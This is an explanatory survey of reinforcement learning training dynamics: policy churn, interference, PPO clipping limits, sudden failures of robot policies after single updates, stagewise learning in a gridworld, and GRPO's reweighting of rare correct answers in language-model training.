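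Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that linearised accounts of training leave out how the network's features change. They add that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, so with an optimizer such as Adam, the real change can differ considerably from the calculated one, even for a small step. They therefore measured side effects directly, by updating a network on one event and recording how its predictions changed for many others.

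### TD learning can reduce interference

High churn might suggest that TD learning makes states interfere with one another more and more. Both groups found the opposite.

Lyle and colleagues made a table in which each row shows how an update on one event changed the prediction for every state. They calculated the table's approximate rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in its rows. The rank is 1 if every update changes all the predictions in the same proportions, and as high as the number of states if each update changes only the prediction for its own state. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's rank rose during training until its updates resembled those of a lookup table, but the rank stayed low in games where the agent found no reward.

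Their explanation starts from the fact that TD learning corrects some kinds of mistake before others. If all of an agent's predictions are too high by the same amount, the target is too high by almost as much as the prediction, so the prediction error is small and learning is slow. If the predictions alternate between too high and too low from one state to the next, the target is wrong in the opposite direction from the prediction, so the prediction error is large. For a table of values with γ = 0.99, the uniform mistake shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the alternating one at 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is 199 times as fast.

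A network learning by TD therefore fits abrupt differences between successive states before it learns the broad pattern of values. To do so, it has to treat neighbouring states separately. Lyle and colleagues argue that this makes learning more stable but leaves the network worse at generalising to states it hasn't seen.

Bengio and colleagues measured how updating a network on one moment of a game affected its errors up to 30 steps before and after it, in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as the values predicted by an expert agent, each update reduced the errors at nearby moments. With bootstrapped targets, the benefit was less than a tenth as large, and with plain gradient descent or one other optimizer, the errors at nearby moments increased slightly.

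Bengio and colleagues suggest that networks reduce the interference between nearby states when an update that improves some predictions would make others worse. They illustrate this conflict with two sequences of predictions, assuming no rewards and no discounting. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each prediction is 1 lower than the next, so every error is +1. In the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1. If the states have similar gradients, an update that raises one prediction raises them all, which improves the predictions throughout the first sequence but makes half of those in the second worse.

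These findings are compatible with high churn. An update whose effect on other states is small by the standards of ordinary regression can still flip the preferred action wherever the action gap is smaller than that effect. In the example with values 2.00 and 1.98, halving both inner products would still bring the two actions' values within 0.005 of each other, and the next similar update would reverse their order.

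### Exploration or accumulated damage

Schaul and colleagues argue that churn can be useful. A greedy agent would normally see very little of a nearly deterministic game. But if its preferred action keeps changing, it also tries alternatives, mostly ones with predicted values close to the best. Its choices can stay consistent for several steps, whereas an agent that explores with occasional random actions often undoes each one on the next step.

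The experimenters tested this idea by removing each source of exploration, random actions and churn, from Double DQN. The standard agent acts at random 1% of the time. When it stopped doing so after an initial phase with many random actions, it still learned well in many games. In another version, the agent chose its actions with a copy of the network refreshed only every 7,500 updates, so most of the churn never affected its behaviour. This sometimes lowered its scores. When they removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

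Churn was a less reliable substitute for random actions in R2D2, which appeared to explore poorly without them in about half the games. Schaul and colleagues think this is mainly because Double DQN begins with a long period of random exploration and goes through about a thousand times as many versions of its network during training.

The agent also needs far less churn than it has. Double DQN kept most of the exploration benefit when it refreshed its acting copy about once every 1,000 updates. Advantage Learning had less churn than Double DQN and scored higher when neither agent took random actions.

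Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, focus on how churn harms learning. They define churn slightly differently, as the change in a network's outputs, both values and policies, for inputs outside the training batch. In their account, an update changes predicted values in states outside the batch, and these values then alter which actions look best. The next update uses the altered values and actions in its targets, so the network learns partly from the previous update's side effects, and the new update adds more.

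Tang and Berseth call this loop the *chain effect*. They derive the bias for two consecutive updates and argue that it can accumulate and amplify itself over a longer run. The loop resembles the way linear TD estimates can grow without limit when one update raises the target for the next, but they don't prove that churn leads to unlimited growth.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states that the agent isn't currently learning from and penalises changes in its outputs for them. For action values, the agent minimises

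ordinary loss + λ × average of [Q now − Q one update ago]²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the average is over the second batch. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the change that the coming update is about to make. Since that change isn't known yet, CHAIN uses the previous update's change instead.

CHAIN reduced churn and improved Double DQN's scores in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The improvements were largest for some of the bigger networks. Tang and Berseth also used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, to train networks four times the usual width to control simulated robots. CHAIN raised the average final return over six runs from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid.

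The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and Double DQN could explore well with a small fraction of its usual churn. Some of Tang and Berseth's experiments also used fixed datasets, where the agent never collects data and so can't explore. On one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, penalising policy churn raised the score from 81 to nearly 100. On a set of maze tasks, the same penalty raised five scores and lowered one. Better scores don't prove that the chain effect was the problem, because a penalty on changing outputs also slows learning and may help in other ways.

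### What PPO clipping limits

A policy-gradient agent need not switch suddenly between nearly tied actions, but each update can still affect many states. In 16 games with randomly generated levels, Lyle and colleagues found that early in training, policy networks generalised updates across states more than value networks did. In a preliminary test by Schaul and colleagues, an agent that learned both a policy and values had about as much churn as their other agents, until its step size shrank to zero.

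Designers often limit these changes with a *trust region*, a range around the current policy within which they expect an update to be reliable. Trust Region Policy Optimization, or TRPO, limits the average difference between the old and new action probabilities over the states the agent has visited. PPO uses a simpler method. For each action in its data, it computes the ratio

r = new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action

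and maximises the smaller of r × advantage and clip(r) × advantage, where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If an action did better than expected, PPO gains nothing from raising its probability by more than 20%, so the gradient for that action becomes zero. If it did worse than expected, the gradient becomes zero once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

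The clip removes the incentive to move r past the limit, but a single step can still overshoot it. At the start of each round of updates, r is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. In an earlier example, a rare action with an advantage of 10 went from a probability of 1% to 6.8% in one step. PPO's first step with the same step size would be identical, taking r to 6.8 when the clip limit is 1.2. The gradient for that action is then zero, so nothing in the clipped objective pulls the probability back down. In practice, designers choose much smaller steps, which makes such a large overshoot unlikely.

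The clipping limit also resets each time the agent collects new data. If an action starts at a probability of 1% and that probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds, it reaches 6.2% without exceeding the limit in any round.

Tang and Berseth point out that PPO applies the clip only to the states in the current batch. Suppose an update on a batch that includes state u raises the probability of an action there by 15%, and a later update on other states raises it by another 20%. The ratio for u is now 1.15 × 1.2 = 1.38, which is outside the intended range, although neither update broke the rule for the states in its own batch. If u comes up again, the clip can prevent a further push in the same direction, but it doesn't undo the change. PPO doesn't limit changes at all for states that never appear in the data.

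Clipping does restrain the policy overall. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020), which compares policies by the situations they lead an agent into, reports that PPO agents with a larger clipping range ε changed their behaviour more over training. The changes also tended to be larger when the return was low, which suggests that the first updates alter behaviour most.

### When one update makes a robot fall

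Neither clipping nor a low churn rate limits how much the agent's return can change. In Pong, the preferred action can change in 5% of states without affecting the score. A walking robot can lose most of its return if the way it places one foot changes slightly.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how single updates affect a policy's return in simulated locomotion. They took 600 policies from different stages of training, 200 each from the algorithms PPO, TD3 and SAC. From each policy, they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch of data, and recorded the return of every updated policy. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every trial began from the same position, so differences in return came only from the updates.

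Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in how widely their returns varied after one update. Nearly all updates had little effect on some policies, but for others, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Rahn and colleagues say such a policy lies in a *noisy neighbourhood*, because the policies one update away from it have very different returns.

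To find out what went wrong, they compared pairs of policies, one successful and one failing, each produced by a single update to the same starting policy. In nearly all pairs, the two robots moved alike and collected rewards at the same rate until one made a sudden misstep. A simulated two-legged walker then fell, which ended the episode. A running robot called HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. They chose starting policies that failed after some updates, so the comparison shows how failures happen, not how common they are.

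The drop is steeper when the task's rules end an episode as soon as the robot falls. Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step for up to 1,000 steps, for a maximum of 3,000. If an update makes it fall at step 200, it earns 600, even though its first 199 steps were as good as before. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that ending episodes this way adds discontinuities to the relation between a policy's weights and its return. Near a discontinuity, the gradient doesn't reflect the drop a short distance away. Wang et al. (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that this relation can even be fractal, meaning that it stays rough at every scale, and that this explains some failures of policy optimisation.

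Even so, the noisy regions have some structure. When Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of two policies from separate training runs, the blend often performed far worse than either policy, which usually didn't happen when both came from the same run. This let them find paths from a noisy neighbourhood to a quieter one, where the policy had a similar return but was much less sensitive to updates.

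In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried to avoid the noisy regions during training. They used a version of PPO that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average, and lowers the advantage in states where that distribution has heavy tails (extreme returns are relatively likely). The table gives the standard deviation of returns after a single update, averaged over ten training runs. The second column gives the correlation between ordinary PPO's value predictions and its returns after these updates, where 1 is perfect.

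| Simulated robot | Correlation of predictions with returns | Spread with ordinary PPO | Spread with the heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Hopper and Walker2D, while returns stayed similar, but increased it by more than half in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues argue that PPO becomes unstable when its value predictions don't track its returns, which would explain why HalfCheetah didn't need the penalty. Four tasks are too few to establish this. Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation between value predictions and returns, yet the penalty reduced the spread by only 27% in Ant.

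The training method may also affect how noisy a policy's neighbourhood is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes adding increasingly large random changes to the weights of trained policies until half of the altered copies could no longer do their task. Some of the policies were trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries many randomly altered copies of a policy and moves towards the better ones. These policies withstood changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure. Random changes differ from learning updates, so the policies may not be as robust to further training.

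## A gridworld agent that improves in jumps

In the robot experiments, one update could undo a skill that had taken thousands of updates to build. Skills can also appear suddenly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that kept to one simple behaviour for hundreds of updates, switched fairly quickly to a better one, and later repeated this pattern. A single lucky reward probably didn't cause these switches, because no reward in the task exceeds 1 and each update averages over thousands of episodes.

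### The mouse and the cheese

The environment is an 11 × 11 grid of open cells surrounded by a wall. The agent, a mouse, starts in a random cell and can move up, down, left or right. If the mouse tries to move into the wall, it stays where it is. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which gives a reward of 1, or when time runs out. Reaching the cheese on step T is worth γ^(T−1), so a shorter path is worth more.

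The cheese is in a random cell in a share m of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Elliott and colleagues illustrate a run with m = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner about 40% of the time, although the figure's caption gives about a third.

A deep network takes the grid as input and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with no baseline, so the reward that follows a move is used in place of the advantage. Each update uses 9,600 parallel copies of the game, and a run lasts 8,138 updates. The mouse and the cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the experimenters could compute exactly the agent's *regret*, which is the best possible average return minus the agent's own.

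### Three stages of behaviour

The untrained network moves at random. Very early in training it reaches a first stage, where it moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever the cheese is. This eventually takes the mouse to the top-left corner, but once the mouse reaches an edge, half its moves run into the wall.

In the second stage, the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if one of those paths allows it. It misses any cheese that is below the mouse or to its right. It goes straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese is, only in the third stage. After 2,000 updates, the mouse in the illustrated run was still in the second stage. A designer who stopped training there would have had an agent that looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner.

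The experimenters assigned a policy to a stage if the distance between its action probabilities and those of a policy of that type was at most 15% of the maximum possible. Lowering this threshold to about 8% changed the measured time between the first two stages by up to 43%, so the exact timing of the transitions is somewhat arbitrary.

They trained 14 or 15 agents for each of twelve combinations of m and γ. Neither setting affected how soon the first stage began. For the transition from the first stage to the second, they fitted the formula

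updates ≈ −180 + 688m + 15.1 ÷ (1 − γ)

which was never wrong by more than about 9%. It gives these times:

| Share of random placements, m | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 600 | 850 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 670 | 920 | 1,670 |
| 0.6 | 740 | 990 | second stage never seen |
| 0.7 | 800 | 1,060 (some runs skipped it) | second stage never seen |

The effect of the discount factor makes sense. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts on the top row, five cells away. A direct route takes five moves, while the first-stage policy needs ten on average. With γ = 0.97, the direct route returns 0.89 and the first-stage policy 0.76. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.96 and 0.91, so there is much less to gain from fixing the fault.

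The effect of m is harder to explain. In the formula, the transition comes about 70 updates later for each 0.1 increase in m. Yet Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger m should give the agent more reason to leave the first stage, because the cheese is more often somewhere else. The size of the possible gain therefore can't be the only thing that determines when the transition happens.

### Why a smooth rule can produce a jump

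A much simpler agent shows how one unchanging rule can produce both a plateau and a jump. The agent has two actions and a single logit. It chooses the better action with probability p, and that action's reward exceeds the other's by a fixed amount.

When the agent chooses an action, that action's logit moves by the step size × (1 − its probability) × the advantage, as Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives. As in the earlier two-action example, a rare action gets a strong push each time, but the agent tries it only a fraction p of the time. Averaged over both actions, the change per update is

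change in logit = α · gap · p(1 − p)

The softmax curve is also nearly flat at both ends, so a small change in the logit changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives, for small steps,

change in p = α · gap · p²(1 − p)²

When the better action is rare, its probability grows slowly because the agent seldom tries it and because a change in its logit barely changes that probability.

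Let one unit of time be 1/(α · gap) updates. If α · gap is 0.01, for example, a unit is 100 updates. The time to get from p₀ to p is then F(p) − F(p₀), where

F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

| Change in p | Time in units |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 95 |

Starting from 0.001, the agent needs about 1,000 units to reach 0.1 and only 27 more to reach 0.9. The plateau lasts roughly 1/p₀ units, so an agent that starts at 0.0001 stays on it for about 10,000 units, but the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 27.

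The gradient here is exact and counts every outcome in proportion to its probability, so no reward is overweighted. The logit rises by 4.7 in the first 1,000 units and by 4.4 in the next 27, so the jump isn't just an effect of plotting probabilities. In the earlier example of four lucky successes, the logit gap closed more slowly with each success, but that example left out the long waits between successes, which cause the plateau.

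The plateau nearly disappears if a teacher always shows the agent the right action, because the average update to the logit is then α(1 − p), without the factor p. The probability p then rises from 0.001 to 0.1 in 4.8/α updates and from 0.1 to 0.9 in another 13/α.

### A straight line through the first 500 units

Suppose someone records p for the first 500 units and fits a straight line to predict the rest. The fit looks good, accounting for 97% of the variation in p.

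| Time in units | Actual p | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 900 | 0.96% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.28% |
| 1,026 | 90% | 0.29% |

On the line, p reaches 90% after about 470,000 units, more than 450 times as long as it actually takes. Recent behaviour is a poor predictor of later behaviour here, even though the task, the reward and the learning rule stay the same.

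Someone who knows the rule can predict the jump. While p is small, 1/p falls by almost exactly 1 per unit. Extending a straight line through the values of 1/p at 0 and 500 units gives a forecast that p will reach 10% at 993 units, and it does so at 1,000. But the forecast requires measuring a very small probability accurately. An evaluator who watched 100 choices at the 500-unit mark would have an 82% chance of never seeing the better action.

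### How learning one thing makes another rarer

The mouse starts out choosing each move about a quarter of the time, so no move is rare yet. The simple derivation applies only if something causes the moves the mouse will need later to become rare.

Interference can do this. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent that faces two situations with a different correct action in each. The policy has separate weights for the two situations, plus a shared weight that favours one action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, then

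rate of change of J₁ = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term gives the same plateau and jump as before, apart from the factor of 2, and the second term is the interference. If J₁ is 0.05 and J₂ is 0.2, the first term is 0.0045 and the second is 0.0076, so J₁ falls while J₂ rises. The interference fades once the agent has mastered the second situation, but J₁ then has to rise from an even lower value.

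With eight situations, most runs in *Ray Interference* went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The long plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network. They also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or from a teacher, because how much it learned about a correct action no longer depended on how often it already chose that action.

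The mouse's second plateau fits this account well. The mouse almost never moves right or down in its first two stages. The many episodes with cheese in the corner reward moving up and left everywhere, and the network shares its weights across the whole grid. By the time the mouse can gain from moving right or down, it rarely tries either.

An action that is good but not the best can have the same effect, even in a single situation. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, consider three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.149 at the start, so the logit of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as that of the best. The policy moves towards the second-best action and needs over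 7,000 updates to escape.

The worst action prolongs the delay because, as long as the agent sometimes chooses it, the average reward stays lower and the second-best action looks better than average. When nearly all the probability is on the second-best action, the best action gains on it only if the best is at least four times as likely as the worst. Mei and Osband propose shrinking the updates that come from rare, bad actions. They prove that this removes the trap for separate logits, but they also construct a case with shared weights where the method can settle on a policy that isn't the best.

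How often the agent collects new data also affects how many updates it needs. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse agents with K ≥ 3 actions, where the best action starts with a small probability x. With fresh data, the number of updates REINFORCE needs grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1) as x shrinks. If the agent instead reuses each batch of choices for about 1/x updates, the number grows no faster than (1/x)·ln(1/x). With three actions and x = 0.001, these expressions are a million and about 7,000, though both leave out constant factors.

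Old data don't help if the agent reweights them to match its current policy. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) studies learning from a fixed log of past choices, where the usual method multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of that action. The paper shows that learning can then stay on a plateau for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. Using the logarithm of the probability instead makes the problem much easier to optimise, at least for policies whose logits are weighted sums of features. The factor p in the derivation comes from multiplying by the policy's probability, whether the data are fresh or old.

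### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues have a different explanation, based on *singular learning theory*. This branch of statistics, developed largely by Sumio Watanabe, studies models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. In their account, learning trades off regret against complexity, and a stage ends when a more complex policy would reduce regret by enough to outweigh its added complexity.

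They measure complexity by the *local learning coefficient*, λ. For a given setting of the weights, the nearby settings whose regret is higher by at most ε fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. When λ is small, much of the neighbourhood works almost equally well, so the weights don't need to be precise.

Suppose a network has two weights, and its regret is w₁² + w₂². The settings with regret below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the regret is only w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings with regret below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Then λ = 1/2, so the second network is simpler by this measure, even though it also has two weights.

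The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Instead of one setting of the weights, it keeps a probability for every setting, and it lowers the probability of those that do badly in the episodes seen so far. After n episodes, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × ln n

Early on, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. Since n grows much faster than ln n, the better policy eventually takes over, at the point where

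n ÷ ln n = (difference in λ) ÷ (difference in regret)

The learner's probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so most of the probability can move from one region to the other over a small range of n.

To estimate λ for a trained network, the experimenters let its weights wander randomly near their trained values and measured how much the regret rose. They did this for 25 agents with m = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

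| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Straight to the corner | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Taken literally, these estimates mean that halving the allowed extra regret would shrink the volume of acceptable weights in the first stage by a factor of 2²⁸ (about 270 million), and in the second by a factor of 2¹²⁶.

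The estimates of λ rose sharply when regret fell, while the overall size of the weights grew steadily. The estimates also contained information that regret did not. In the third stage, they gradually declined even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The experimenters also estimated λ using only episodes with cheese in the corner, where regret is zero in both the second and third stages. The transition between those stages often still appeared as a spike or a change of slope, though these estimates were much noisier.

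### What the theorem covers

Elliott and colleagues prove that, with enough episodes, their idealised learner follows this trade-off between regret and λ. The proof requires that no episode can return more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in the gridworld if the network can represent an optimal policy, because a move always has the same result. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition that must be checked in each case.

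It isn't obvious that the policies in the first two stages are local optima. On the top row, moving up achieves nothing, so making the agent slightly more likely to go left instead would lower the regret. The first-stage policy is a local optimum only if every small change to the network's weights that causes this shift does at least as much harm elsewhere.

No theorem connects the idealised learner to gradient descent, which holds one setting of the weights and changes it a little at a time. Elliott and colleagues call this connection an open problem. Their experiment supports a resemblance between the two, because the agent's stages come in order of increasing complexity, as the theory predicts. They chose the settings for the 25 agents because those made two transitions most likely, so the experiment doesn't show how common such stages are.

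If n is the number of episodes the agent has seen, the idealised learner switches policies much sooner than the real agent did. The estimates of λ for the first two stages differ by 98. If their regret differs by 0.1, the idealised learner should switch after about 8,900 episodes, which is fewer than one update uses. The real agent took about 1,000 updates. Even a regret difference of 0.005 would put the switch at about 25 updates, and the mouse gains more than 0.005 just from corner episodes that start on the top or left edge. So λ may help explain which policies the agent passes through, but it doesn't explain how long the agent stays with them.

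### Telling the explanations apart

The two-action agent shows that a plateau doesn't require a difference in complexity between policies. Always choosing one action is the mirror image of always choosing the other, so the two policies are equally complex, yet the agent can spend 1,000 units near the wrong one.

The mouse's first plateau is a problem for the softmax account, though. In that stage, up and left each have a probability of 50%, so neither move is rare and p²(1 − p)² is at its largest. The network has to learn to choose based on where the mouse is, which the two-action derivation doesn't model. The complexity account can accommodate this, because a policy that ignores the mouse's position is simpler than one that uses it. The agents were also trained with Adam, so a small gradient needn't mean slow learning.

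Some existing results fit both accounts. A higher discount factor shrinks the gain from leaving the first stage, so both predict a longer wait. But if a larger m increases that gain, as Elliott and colleagues argue, both wrongly predict a shorter wait.

The agents that skipped the second stage are slightly better evidence for the complexity account. On that account, an intermediate policy is worth adopting only if it removes enough regret to justify the complexity it adds. When m and γ are both high, going efficiently to the corner removes a smaller share of the regret, so the idealised learner gains less by stopping there. This matches the direction of the results, but the estimates of λ vary too much between runs to predict where the skipping should begin. Interference might also explain the skipping, since more random placements mean more reward for going right and down.

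A more decisive experiment would slightly raise a second-stage agent's probability of moving right and down, without otherwise changing what it has learned. If rarity causes the delay, doubling a probability of 0.1% should roughly halve the wait. In the complexity account, the learner's starting preferences add only a constant to each region's score, and that constant matters less as n grows.

Another option is to keep the grid, reward and network the same but change the learning rule, for example by shrinking the updates from rare, bad moves as Mei and Osband do. This wouldn't change the regret or λ of any policy, because neither depends on how the agent reached it. If the second plateau disappeared, its length must have come from the learning rule. If the agent still passed through the same policies in the same order, only faster, that would favour complexity as the explanation of the order.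 Giving each cheese position its own network would be less informative, because it would remove the interference and change λ at the same time.

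## One correct answer among many wrong ones in language-model training

In the gridworld, an agent could stay on a plateau because it rarely tried the moves it needed. A language model that solves a hard maths problem once in a thousand attempts is in a similar position, because it can learn to solve the problem only from its rare correct answers. A popular training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives those answers extra weight. Researchers disagree about how much extra weight they get and whether it helps.

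### From sixteen answers to one update

Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train language models on maths. The training program gives the model a problem, called a *prompt*, and samples a group of answers, say 16. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ:

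advantage = (reward − μ) ÷ σ

GRPO's last step is a policy-gradient update, usually with PPO's clipping, that applies each answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict values.

Suppose one of the 16 answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or 0.242. The correct answer's advantage is 0.9375 ÷ 0.242 = 3.87, and each wrong answer's is −0.26. *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant by Zichen Liu and colleagues, does not divide by the standard deviation. It also changes how an answer's length affects the update, but that change is not relevant here.

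| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | No division: correct | No division: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

A group with one success doesn't produce a larger update than an evenly split group, though. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for a whole group is exactly

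σ × (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the wrong ones)

where each gradient is that of the answer's log-probability. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. The factor σ is 0.242 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for eight. On this measure, the group with one success pushes about half as hard as the evenly split group under GRPO, and less than a quarter as hard without the division.

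With one success, however, the positive half of the update comes from a single answer. The model becomes more likely to repeat everything about that answer, including wording and habits that had nothing to do with solving the problem. With eight correct answers, these irrelevant features partly cancel out.

### How the division changes the objective

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. If the groups are very large, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, which is the gradient of p. Dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

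∇p ÷ √(p(1−p))

So GRPO weights each small improvement in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 50%, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 31.6 at 0.1%.

An agent that follows this update is no longer maximising its average success rate. It is maximising the average of some function f(p) whose slope is 1/√(p(1−p)), and that function is

f(p) = 2·arcsin(√p)

The slope of arcsin(x) is 1/√(1−x²), and the slope of √p is 1/(2√p). By the chain rule, the slope of 2 arcsin(√p) is therefore 1/√(p(1−p)). Dr. GRPO's objective is p.

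Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem, but they weight partial progress differently. Raising a success rate from 0 to 1% adds 0.20 to GRPO's objective, while raising one from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02. Dr. GRPO's objective rises by the same amount in both cases. According to Bay and Yearick, Liu and colleagues called GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a *difficulty bias* and removed the division for that reason.

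The bias is in how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. For right-or-wrong rewards, the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it changes the size of the group's update but not its direction. An agent trained on only one prompt would learn the same thing at a different speed.

To estimate the effect on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so most of the difference disappeared.

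### A shorter plateau

The two-action agent from the gridworld discussion took about 1,000 units of time to raise the probability of its better action from 0.001 to 0.1. The same calculation, with one logit and exact gradients, applies here if one action stands for the correct answer and the other for all wrong answers.

Without the division, the logit changes by α·p(1−p) per update, where α is the step size. Dividing by √(p(1−p)) gives

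change in logit = α·√(p(1−p))

Multiplying by p(1−p), as before, turns this into

change in p = α·(p(1−p))^1.5

The exponent was 2 without the division. If a unit of time is 1/α updates, the time from one probability to another is the difference between the two values of

H(p) = 2(2p − 1) ÷ √(p(1−p))

H is −63.2 at p = 0.001 and −5.3 at p = 0.1, so the climb takes about 58 units. The last column of the table is based on the average update from real groups of 16 instead of the exact gradient, calculated with a sum that Bay and Yearick derive.

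| Change in p | No division | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 | 236 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

With groups of 16, the climb from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 263 units instead of 58, because a group of 16 can't measure a success rate as low as 0.001. If the group contains any successes, its measured rate is at least 1 in 16, so the division multiplies the advantages by at most 4.1, while the formula for large groups gives 31.6.

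Part of the remaining gain comes only from taking larger steps. Dividing by σ at least doubles every update, because σ is never above 0.5. If GRPO's step size were halved so that both methods moved equally fast at a success rate of 50%, the climb would take about 116 units with very large groups and 526 with groups of 16. Without the division, groups of 16 need about 1,066 units, so the reweighting itself cuts the plateau roughly in half.

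The division also makes the later jump less abrupt relative to the climb before it. Without the division, the climb to 0.1 takes about 37 times as long as the jump from 0.1 to 0.9. With it, the climb takes about 23 times as long for groups of 16 and 5 times as long for very large groups.

### Waiting for the first success

These times describe average progress, but a real run is much less steady. At p = 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups have only wrong answers, so every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. It takes about 63 groups on average to get one with a success, and the logit then rises by 0.242α with the division or 0.059α without it. The division makes this rise larger but doesn't shorten the wait for the first success.

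Often all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 32% of groups of 16 on Big-Math, and in 17% of groups of 64. A third method, DAPO, discards such groups and samples again. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts its own logit, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many answers. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Since no two prompts shared a weight, the simulation leaves out interference, which slowed learning in the earlier examples.

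*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how much can depend on a few early successes. Hou trained OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When given only the question, the model initially answered 0.23% of the problems correctly. Each training step used 256 answers, so on average fewer than one was correct at the start. After 80 steps, two runs that differed only in their random seed had reached accuracies of 8.9% and 1.3%.

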